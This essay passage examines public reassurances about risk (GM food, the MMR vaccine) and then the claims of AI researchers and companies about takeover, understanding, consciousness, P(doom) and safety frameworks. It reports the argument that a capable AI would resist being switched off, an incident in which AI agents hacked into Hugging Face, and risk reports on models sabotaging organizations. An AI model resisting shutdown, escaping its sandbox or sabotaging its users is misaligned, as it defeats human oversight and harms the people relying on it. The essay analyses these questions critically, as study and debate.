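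Porter reported in *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated* that defenders of the system called the criticism short-sighted and ill-informed. Henry Miller (1999), a former US food and drug regulator, replied that the critics had misunderstood a term that was never meant as a scientific principle. Others pointed out that regulators did more than compare chemistry. For one herbicide-tolerant soya bean, British advisers had considered whether the inserted gene was stable over several generations, whether the new protein was toxic to mice, how quickly digestion broke it down, and whether the bean contained more of the proteins that cause soya allergy.

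These replies are convincing about the tests but do little to justify reassuring the public with the phrase "substantial equivalence". If it is only a starting point for deciding what to test, a shopper who hears it has not learned the result of any test. She would have learned more from the sentence "we fed the new protein to mice and it did not poison them".

Nobody has shown that the reassurance about GM foods was wrong. The Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Substantial equivalence’*, an article on a site that favours the technology, cites a consensus among scientific bodies on three continents that GM foods are as safe as others. It also notes that the campaign site GMO Inside still criticises American regulators for relying on the phrase. The European Union requires GM foods to be authorized and labelled before sale, but Petetin observes in *Precaution and Equivalence* that its rules still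 contain this controversial concept. A safety assessment can evidently be careful even when its public description is vague.

### Were parents wrong to remember the burger?

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues described 12 children and suggested that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. The government quickly told parents that the vaccine was safe, and it was right. Sound studies found no extra autism cases after the vaccine. Researchers could check this claim far better than the one about beef. In the interview *Controversies and challenges of vaccination*, the epidemiologist Elizabeth Miller (2015) explained that her team could link computerized health records with vaccination records to look for such cases.

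Vaccination coverage in England fell anyway, from 92 percent in 1995–96 to 80 percent in 2003–04, according to *The MMR vaccination and autism controversy in United Kingdom 1998–2005* (Burgess, Burgess and Leask, 2006). Measles returned, and Miller says that two children died who could not be vaccinated because their immune systems were weak.

*Parents' champions vs. vested interests* (Hilton, Petticrew and Hunt, 2007) describes discussions with 72 parents in central Scotland in 2002 and 2003. The parents brought up BSE themselves. They remembered how John Gummer, the minister who called beef "perfectly safe", had fed his daughter a hamburger in 1990. They compared him with Tony Blair, the prime minister, who would not say whether his baby son had had the MMR vaccine. One mother said the official assurances "reeked" of earlier health scandals.

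Another mother said that "no evidence of harm" did not comfort her, because it only meant that nobody had done the research. Her suspicion was sensible, and would have served her well in 1990, when officials were reassuring the public about beef. But researchers had looked for harm from the vaccine, and she had no easy way to tell the difference. Health visitors, the nurses who advise new parents, could not solve the problem by changing their tone. Some parents questioned their motives when they sounded certain, and some took vague answers as a sign that the vaccine was dangerous.

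Burgess and colleagues agree that BSE had undermined official assurances, but it is much harder to say how many vaccinations were missed as a result. Britain had lost confidence in a vaccine before anyone had heard of BSE. *The impact of a vaccine scare on parental views* reports that coverage fell from 80 to 30 percent during the whooping cough scare of the 1970s, which Donald Acheson remembered when he worried about public reactions to BSE. That drop was four times as large as the one over MMR. *Investigating the pertussis resurgence in England and Wales* reports that coverage had recovered to 92 percent by 1992, when ministers had been calling beef safe for years and the public had not yet learned otherwise.

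Parents also had other reasons for doubt. Family doctors earned payments for meeting vaccination targets, and the health service refused to pay for separate vaccines. Newspapers and broadcasters gave both sides equal coverage, and 53 percent of people in one survey assumed that the evidence was equal too. Vaccination rates fell further in Britain than in other countries that heard about Wakefield's claim, which fits the idea that BSE made the fall worse, but the British press also covered the claim very heavily. The Scottish parents used BSE to explain their distrust, but neither they nor the researchers could know whether they would have trusted the government without it.

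The government could not honestly have promised that no vaccine would ever cause harm. Miller describes a pandemic flu vaccine that caused narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in about 1 in 55,000 people, mostly children and adolescents. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 165,000 vaccinated people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Sleep doctors noticed the problem only after the vaccine was in general use.

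### Why these cases give no failure rate

NASA's managers were wrong despite giving a precise figure, and the regulators of GM food may well have been right when they used a vague phrase. A reassurance with no clear meaning is a good reason to ask for a better one, but it doesn't show that there is a danger. Public distrust is also poor evidence that the speaker made a mistake, since parents doubted the MMR vaccine even though researchers had tested the reassurance and it was true.

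These cases don't give a reliable failure rate, because each is famous for some reason and a different selection would give a different count. Even Benjamin and colleagues, who compared predictions with thousands of rocket flights and reactor-years, deliberately chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, where underestimates are most likely to show up.

To measure how often scientific reassurances fail, a researcher could list every reassurance that one food agency issued in one decade before checking which had failed. She would have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, which is impossible for statements as vague as "no significant risk". For a disease that incubates as slowly as vCJD, she might have to wait another ten years or more for the result.

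## What have AI researchers said machines cannot do or be?

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, asked a panel of prominent computer scientists to consider where their work might lead. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that its members doubted people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. They also doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. One group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

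Some panelists also wanted more research to better define "intelligence explosion." The panel was therefore ready to call an event unlikely before its members had agreed what it was. They did have one reason for comfort that outsiders could check, the slow pace of progress. The chairs wrote that AI scientists openly called this pace somewhat disappointing.

Researchers have told the public that machines are far from human-level intelligence, that they do not really understand anything, and that they are not conscious. Some evidence supports each claim, but researchers define "intelligence", "understanding" and "consciousness" in conflicting ways.

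### Robot overlords

The 2009 report traced the public's worries to laypeople and to decades of science fiction. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by a panel of seventeen experts convened by the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, similarly calls the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional, and adds that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". In 2023 BCS, a professional body formerly called the British Computer Society, published an open letter that more than 1,300 people signed. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that the tech community didn't believe in "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", according to UKTN's *AI won't be 'evil robot overlords', says BCS chief* (2023). In October 2026 Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize for his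 work on neural networks, told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was only science fiction, as 박 (2026) reported for a South Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

These statements are boundary-work, in Gieryn's sense, because they place the worry outside science, where scientists need not answer it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years after the AAAI panel, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had struck members as alarmist. Yet one early warning came from Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who wrote in 1951, "We should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in AAAI, 2025).

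The 2025 report from AAAI, the society behind the 2008 panel, also sets out the argument for the modern warnings. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a capable machine may pursue an objective slightly different from the one its designers intended. King Midas, for example, got the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat. Whatever the objective, the machine will achieve more of it if it keeps running and has more resources, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. The argument does not require the machine to be evil or to look like a robot, so pointing out that *The Terminator* is fiction does not answer it. A critic could instead reply that engineers will specify objectives well enough, or that they will notice mistakes while the machine is still weak.

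Many experts don't know the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek to survive and gain resources. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried. This doesn't show that ignorance made them calm, since people who find a worry silly have little reason to read about it. The sample is also small. Only one in ten of the people invited replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. (The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.)

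Researchers also had an honourable reason for avoiding talk of the distant future. AAAI's 2025 report describes how the field went through several "winters" because it had promised too much. Before the recent boom, many researchers avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence" and learned not to speculate. When a scientist says that machines are nowhere near human intelligence, she may be trying to prevent another bubble. But a worried listener also takes her to mean that there is nothing to fear, and she may have thought much less about that meaning.

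### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," according to Fortune (2016). He admitted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, and said he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject. In an earlier interview, which Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* reproduces, he guessed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or maybe thousands of years, and said that was too far away for him to work on productively.

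Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is persuasive because we can count the people on Mars. There are none, and if settlers went there, we would have decades to watch the colony grow before it became crowded. Ng had no comparable count for AI, because nobody could say how many steps separated the systems of 2016 from dangerous ones, or whether people would recognize the last few.

The phrase "killer robots" is also ambiguous. It ordinarily means machines that select and kill people, and armies now use such weapons. AAAI's 2025 report states that autonomous weapons "have arrived in force". Ng meant machines that turn against people of their own accord. By 2017 he was linking that danger to consciousness, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient". But a machine that feels nothing could still do damage if its objective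 were badly specified, so the lack of a path to sentience is not evidence of safety.

Ng thought that talk of evil machines was hiding a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. The Stanford panel also expected AI to disrupt work, but it warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting mistakes would slow the technology or drive it underground, and hinder research on making it safe. British officials had a similar concern about vaccines during the BSE epidemic. Such a concern can be sincere and even correct, but it gives experts a motive to reassure people regardless of how large the danger is.

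### Smarter than a house cat

A researcher leaving OpenAI said that people urgently needed to learn how to control machines much smarter than themselves. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied in 2024 that this could wait until somebody had at least "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a cat. That October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI's supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. TechSpot notes that he had called such warnings "ridiculous" the year before.

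He explained the comparison by saying that cats have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity to plan, and that the AI systems of 2024 had none of these. This is much better than just saying that AI is "not really intelligent", because researchers can devise a test for each of the four abilities. But "smarter than a cat" also requires a way to combine different abilities into an overall judgment. The comparison provides no way to weigh a cat's ability to leap onto a narrow shelf it has never seen before against a chatbot's ability to explain a tax return.

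By October 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, a company pursuing a different kind of AI. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their models. He also said many people in AI safety had "an agenda to push", and called the head of Anthropic "deluded".

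He may be right about the sandboxes, which other engineers can inspect. But in 2024 he had told people not to worry because the machines were too stupid. Two years later, after the machines had broken into a company, he said not to worry because the people guarding them had been careless. That is reassuring only if people guard the next systems better, and he himself thought that many AI companies did not understand cybersecurity.

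In Seoul that month, LeCun said that current AI merely reproduced knowledge people had already accumulated, with two large exceptions, mathematics and software development. He added that AI was not smart enough to control humanity. That is true, but few of the people he was answering think today's systems could, and they are worried about later ones. He replied to that worry by saying that AI would improve gradually in many areas, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear.

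### Human-level by whose definition?

Whether AI is "far from human-level" depends on what counts as human-level. The usual benchmark is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which researchers define in very different ways. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which people think they agree because the term is familiar. The paper quotes OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Field's survey defined AGI as a system that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. In November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than half, and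 provisionally at 65 percent.

Systems would rank differently under these definitions. A machine that designed new antibiotics better than any chemist but could not plan a family's week might meet Field's definition and would fail Legg's. A machine as capable as an average office worker might meet Legg's definition even if it never published a scientific paper.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, made the most detailed attempt to measure AGI. They defined it as an AI that thinks at least as flexibly and as well as an educated adult. They used a standard theory of human intelligence, which psychologists had built from a century of test results, to divide intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 percent each, and tested machines on tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got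 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

We can use these results to check part of LeCun's comparison. GPT-4 scored zero on memory storage and on the reasoning tasks, which include planning, so his claim had some support on those abilities. GPT-5 still had no lasting memory but earned most of the marks for reasoning. A cat would score zero for mathematics and reading, so its total would probably be lower than either model's. LeCun could reasonably object that the tests leave out much of what a cat does well, since Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded physical skills.

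The total also depends on the equal weights. If we leave out memory storage, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to 63 percent. If we count it for half, the score drops to 32 percent. A person who could never form another memory but had perfect marks for everything else would score 90 percent under the published weights, though few employers would consider that person 90 percent as useful as someone who could form memories.

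*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for its tested methods and precise comparison group. But it notes that the definition doesn't specify whether success counts if a machine succeeds only when someone prompts it. A deeper doubt concerns construct validity, because the ten abilities come from patterns in human test scores, and a test that predicts how a person will cope at work may predict much less about a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

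Recent results are just as uneven. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Two months later the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. An AI system can therefore be far above human level in mathematics and still be below it in ordinary office work.

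### Which claims were wrong?

The Stanford panel made the clearest mistake. It wrote in 2016 that AI systems were specialized for particular tasks and that each application needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". That was fair at the time, but the panel expected growth in similarly specialized applications up to 2030. Today one model can write software, translate letters and tutor a child in chemistry. The panel was too optimistic, however, about self-driving vehicles, which it expected to be common soon, and most Americans still drive themselves ten years later.

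Ng was wrong that nobody could usefully work on the problem of machines with bad goals. AAAI's 2025 report says that, because of advances in language models, some lines of thought are "no longer" futuristic, including how to get AI to do what people really want. It adds that developers now steer a system with plain English instructions about how a wise person would respond, a method most AI researchers would have laughed at five years earlier. Ng's guess that an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years remains open, because nobody has said what would count as turning evil.

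The Stanford panel mainly reassured the public that AI was not "an imminent threat to humankind". If "imminent" means within a decade, the panel was right, because humankind has survived the ten years since. The panel also thought it unlikely that anyone would build machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" in the near future. Companies now sell agents that pursue a goal for many hours, but people supply the goal. A defender of the panel can say that such goals are not self-sustaining, while a critic can say that they are long-term, and the report provides no way to settle the disagreement.

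It is also hard to judge whether the 2008–09 panel was right. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This looks like a small step towards computers that design better computers. Whether it is the start of an intelligence explosion depends on how that term is defined, and some panelists had asked for a definition. At least the panel based its reassurance on a stated reason that could turn out to be wrong, and some of its members' colleagues noticed when it did. According to Selman's slides, the mood had changed about five years later among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

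The British letter cannot be proved wrong in the same way. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* states that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". If AI does great harm, a signatory can reply that somebody must have got a critical decision wrong. The letter was a campaign statement before the first international summit on AI safety, and BCS describes its purpose as countering "AI doom". The letter's demand for professional standards was sensible. But the condition about critical decisions undermines the flat denial of an existential threat, because a technology that is harmless only when people make the right decisions may be a threat when they don't.

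Respondents to the survey that accompanied AAAI's 2025 report expressed a more careful doubt. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took the survey, 67 percent of them from academia and 53 percent from North America. But respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31 percent answered the questions about AI with a physical body. If the same share answered the questions about AGI, the 76 percent is a share of about 147 people.

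The researchers may still be right, but it will be hard to tell. When a company adds a new training method to an old type of model, respondents will disagree about whether that is a new approach or a current one scaled up. The public also can't infer from the answer how long it has, since someone could invent the missing method next year. Newspaper readers may find the figure reassuring, but the researchers were answering a question about engineering.

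### "It does not understand"

One researcher in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey was most worried that people failed to see that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another had no worries, because "it's just a software". LeCun said in Seoul that systems which depend on what they have learned do not sufficiently understand the real world.

The philosopher John Searle gave this view its best-known defence in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand the messages. Searle concluded that a computer could pass any test of conversation without understanding anything, because it too only follows rules for handling symbols. Critics replied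 that the whole system of man, rulebook and room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

If Searle is right, no test of behaviour can show that a machine understands, and nobody can predict what a machine will do from the claim that it doesn't understand. If the rulebook in his Chinese room is good enough to produce instructions for breaking into a bank's computers, the instructions will work whether or not anyone in the room understands them, so his argument gives the bank's customers no reason to feel safer.

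When AI researchers say that machines cannot do something, most mean something they can test. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed asking machines what "it" refers to in pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". A reader who knows about trophies and suitcases will see that "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque hoped that a machine would need common sense to answer such questions correctly. By 2019 language models were getting about 90 percent of them right, yet few researchers concluded that the models had common sense.

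Researchers had good reasons to be suspicious, though this may look like moving the goalposts. Also in 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which the machine reads an argument and picks which of two assumptions would make it work. A Google model called BERT scored 77 percent, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that the model was exploiting accidental clues, such as the word "not", which appeared more often in the right answers. They added a mirror image of each question, with the conclusion reversed and the answers swapped, so that "not" no longer helped identify the right answer. BERT's score fell to about the level of guessing, which showed that the original test had mostly measured how well a model could spot clues.

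Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that AI researchers often name a modest result after a human ability. One team presented a model's ability to link specific objects to a more general visual setting as evidence of "imagination". Researchers should take the same care when interpreting failures. A model that fails an oddly worded puzzle may lack understanding, or it may have misread the format, as people sometimes do.

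Other researchers study a model's internal activity rather than its answers. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model chose moves that were legal in the new position. If understanding means having an internal model of the thing described and using it, this program understood something about an Othello board. But the board has only 64 squares, and the result doesn't show how well a larger model understands something more complex, such as a hospital or a marriage.

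In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in language processing, who split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some nontrivial sense", with 51 percent agreeing that it could. AAAI's 2025 report argues that an agent cannot learn how to act for itself in the world by passively observing text or video. Today's agents don't refute this, because developers also train them by trial and error. But a user who has heard that chatbots learn only from text might wrongly conclude that AI systems cannot act.

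In December 2026 people are no closer to agreeing on whether machines understand, but they no longer need an answer to judge what machines can do. Mathematicians can use the Navier–Stokes proof without deciding whether its authors understood water. Epoch AI found that models struggled to pick out the main results of a piece of research, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A manager deciding what to delegate will learn more from these findings than from being told that the model doesn't understand.

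### "It is not conscious"

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. He had asked it about its feelings and rights, and its replies had included the claim that it was a person. A Google spokesman said there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)". He said such systems imitate the exchanges in millions of sentences and can improvise on any fantastical topic. Google later dismissed Lemoine, saying that his claims were wholly unfounded and that he had broken its confidentiality rules.

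The spokesman's explanation was a good reply to Lemoine's evidence. A system that learned from human writing will talk about feelings as humans do, whether or not it has any. When the *Post*'s reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no, and Lemoine objected that she had not treated it like one. Answers that change with what the questioner expects are weak evidence either way. But the explanation only undercuts the evidence for sentience, and Google did not tell the public what its "evidence against" was or what result would have changed its conclusion.

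A year later Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, including neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers, proposed a way to look for such evidence. They took several scientific theories of consciousness and asked what a machine would need to be conscious under each. According to one, global workspace theory, a brain is conscious of information when that information enters a small shared space and becomes available to many specialized processes at once. An engineer can check a system's design for both features. The group drew up 14 indicators from this and other theories. They judged that no system of 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators. Many of them published a revised account of the method in 2025.

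The list depends on the assumption, which the group stated openly, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects that assumption. He has said that only biological beings can be conscious, and that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Suppose engineers build a system with all 14 indicators. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that computation can produce consciousness, and a 20 percent chance that, if it can, this system is conscious, should put the chance that the system is conscious at 10 percent. Suleyman would still put it near zero, even if the two agreed on every measurement of the machine.

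Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning interests that people ought to take into account. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards them, which applies only in extreme cases. That December, Suleyman called the protection of AI welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. His claim is about consequences and could be true even if the models were conscious. Anthropic and Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, also have a commercial stake in the question. Microsoft would find it awkward to sell something that could suffer, while Anthropic seems to have built something remarkable if its product might have feelings.

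Researchers were already uncertain about this. In Field's survey, 57 percent agreed that some AIs, "now or in the future", might have a welfare that people should care about. Because the question also covered the future, we can't tell how many had existing systems in mind. By contrast, the AAAI panel's 2009 report discussed machines that express emotions "when such feelings do not exist in reality", as though the absence of feelings needed no argument.

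Under most scientific theories, Google was probably right that LaMDA was not sentient. But in 2022 it expressed more confidence than the science could support in order to dismiss an employee's claim. Google could have said just as accurately that it did not know how to tell, and that the employee's conversations with LaMDA were not good evidence, though this would have been harder to turn into a headline.

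### Are the warnings any better defined?

People who warn about AI use undefined terms as freely as people who reassure the public about it. "Superintelligence" usually means a machine far more intelligent than any human. Nobody uses the word for the Navier–Stokes agents, which were superhuman at one problem. But if researchers can't agree on how to tell whether a machine has reached human level, they can't agree on what counts as far above it.

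The other common term is P(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. At least one of them must be badly wrong, but neither can use past cases to show which. The seismologists who estimated a 2 percent risk at L'Aquila had records of how earlier earthquake swarms had ended, but no comparable record exists for civilizations that built superintelligent machines.

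Averaging such guesses in a survey doesn't solve the problem. In 2023 the group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Field, roughly 40 percent of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome a chance of more than 10 percent. Extinction has a clear meaning, but respondents can interpret "severe disempowerment" differently. If people in 2100 lived long and comfortable lives while machines made every important decision, some respondents would count that as severe disempowerment and others would welcome it. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the survey for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future, and for hiding how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk.

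Warnings can be as hard to refute as reassurances. Forlini reports a viral post by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who wrote that the companies' employees sincerely believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The claim includes a date, but if everyone is alive in 2031, the employees can still say that it *could* have happened, just as Calman could say that "safe" had never meant "no risk".

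Critics also suspect that companies emphasize extreme outcomes to make their work seem more important and to distract from harm they are already causing. AAAI's 2025 report describes this concern, but questions whether a company benefits from a story in which its product ends humanity. LeCun, who disagrees with the warnings, called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

All this is a strong objection to stating a P(doom) of 99 percent as though it were a measurement, but it doesn't support the claim that "AI is not an existential threat". If nobody can measure the danger, nobody is entitled to announce that it is absent or nearly certain. "We cannot rule it out" is a weaker claim than either and needs less evidence. But people can say the same of many imaginary disasters, so those who warn about AI should still give the public a reason to take this one more seriously,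 such as the argument about badly specified objectives, and say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

### What do researchers worry about most?

Many AI researchers think the argument about extinction is a distraction. In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that politicians and the media give to long-term dangers, and concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

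The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk partly reflects how the team drew its categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) separately. One answer in the safety category was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready". Together with existential risk, these categories make up as much as 12 percent of the answers, or somewhat less if the same answers appear in several categories. Grouping malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use in the same way gives nearly 25 percent, so concern about what people do with AI was still about twice as common.

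A more serious limit is that respondents named one thing and were not asked how likely it was. A researcher might think AI has a 10 percent chance of ending civilization but worry more about fraudsters using it to rob pensioners this year. Few people would find her opinion reassuring, but she would count among the 96.6 percent who did not name existential risk, as would someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion.

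Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely than the others to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 percent against 1 percent) and less likely to worry most about hype (2 percent against 10 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so the two groups may have disagreed partly about what the term meant. Respondents were self-selected, and more than three-quarters worked in universities or research organizations. They answered two years before the hacking incidents of 2026.

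Other surveys suggest that researchers hold mixed views that neither a reassurance nor a warning captures. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which found that 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. In Field's sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements, and a journalist could truthfully quote them as either worried or unworried.

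Researchers can worry about present harms without opposing research on later ones. Of the people who answered the ethics and safety questions for AAAI's 2025 report, 75 percent named misinformation as one of the most pressing ethical challenges, and 56 percent thought that the people working on short-term and long-term dangers should coordinate more.

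## What do AI companies mean by a safe model?

After training a model, an AI company must decide whether to sell it. The largest developers have written policies for this decision, and most of these policies are similar. The company names a few disasters it wants to prevent and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model could make that disaster noticeably more likely. Staff and outside partners test new models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Somebody then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company publishes the judgement in words such as "low risk".

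For biological weapons, testers can count how many questions about laboratory work a model answers correctly and how often paid hackers get past its filters. But to know the chance of an epidemic, the company would have to estimate how many people want to start one, how many of them would ask this model for help, and how many would fail anyway. Testing the model cannot provide those figures, so the company has to rely on judgement when it concludes that the risk is low.

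The policies also cover only some harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what the field includes. They argued that people in the field tend to think of catastrophes from future systems, although AI harms also include bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using a chatbot has good reason to call the chatbot unsafe, but her loss doesn't contradict a company's claim that the risk of catastrophe is low.

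OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. After a disaster, anyone could check whether it met that definition. But before releasing a highly capable model, OpenAI required only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that its own reviews had to show how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels". Kenneth Calman's definition of "safe" as free from unacceptable risk also didn't specify what risk was acceptable. Someone who would accept a 1 in a million chance of thousands of deaths, but not 1 in 1,000, can't tell from OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's wording whether the company agrees with her.

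### How low is "very low"?

Anthropic gives outsiders more to examine. It publishes risk reports, long documents in which it makes its case for how dangerous its models are. The *Risk Report* it published in February 2026 covers four threats. Anthropic rated two risks "very low but not negligible": that a model would sabotage an organization relying on it, and that a model would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. It called the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty.

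The summary attaches no numbers to these ratings. Calman put "negligible" below one in a million, so on his scale "not negligible" would mean at least one in a million, but "very low" still has no upper limit. That limit matters a great deal when the harm is enormous. Many people would call both a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-a-thousand risk very low, but for a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, the first amounts to 800 expected deaths and the second to 800,000.

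Anthropic uses two extremes to explain how likely it considers sabotage. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. A reader can at least see from these descriptions that the risk rises as companies hand over more work.

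Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 percent or more. A 50 percent increase could mean a rise from 2 percent to 3 percent, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. Without a starting figure, a reader can't tell how large an increase Anthropic has in mind.

For each risk, Anthropic also judges how much its systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, and how large the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. These can differ widely. If five rivals sold models that were equally helpful to a poisoner, withdrawing Anthropic's might not prevent any poisonings. The risk added by Anthropic's model would then be close to zero, even if the six models together were very dangerous.

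Finally, the company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing to develop AI kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things. That may be true, but it depends on a judgment like how many allergic reactions are worth fresher food, and the company's own employees made that judgment.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the company's summer 2025 models. Anthropic's later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, used almost the same phrase. The risk may have stayed the same, but it could also have tripled, and both levels might still count as "very low".

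### Sixteen members of staff

If AI systems could do research by themselves, technology might advance fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to give machines with dangerous goals great influence. Anthropic concluded in February that this risk was very low. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion.

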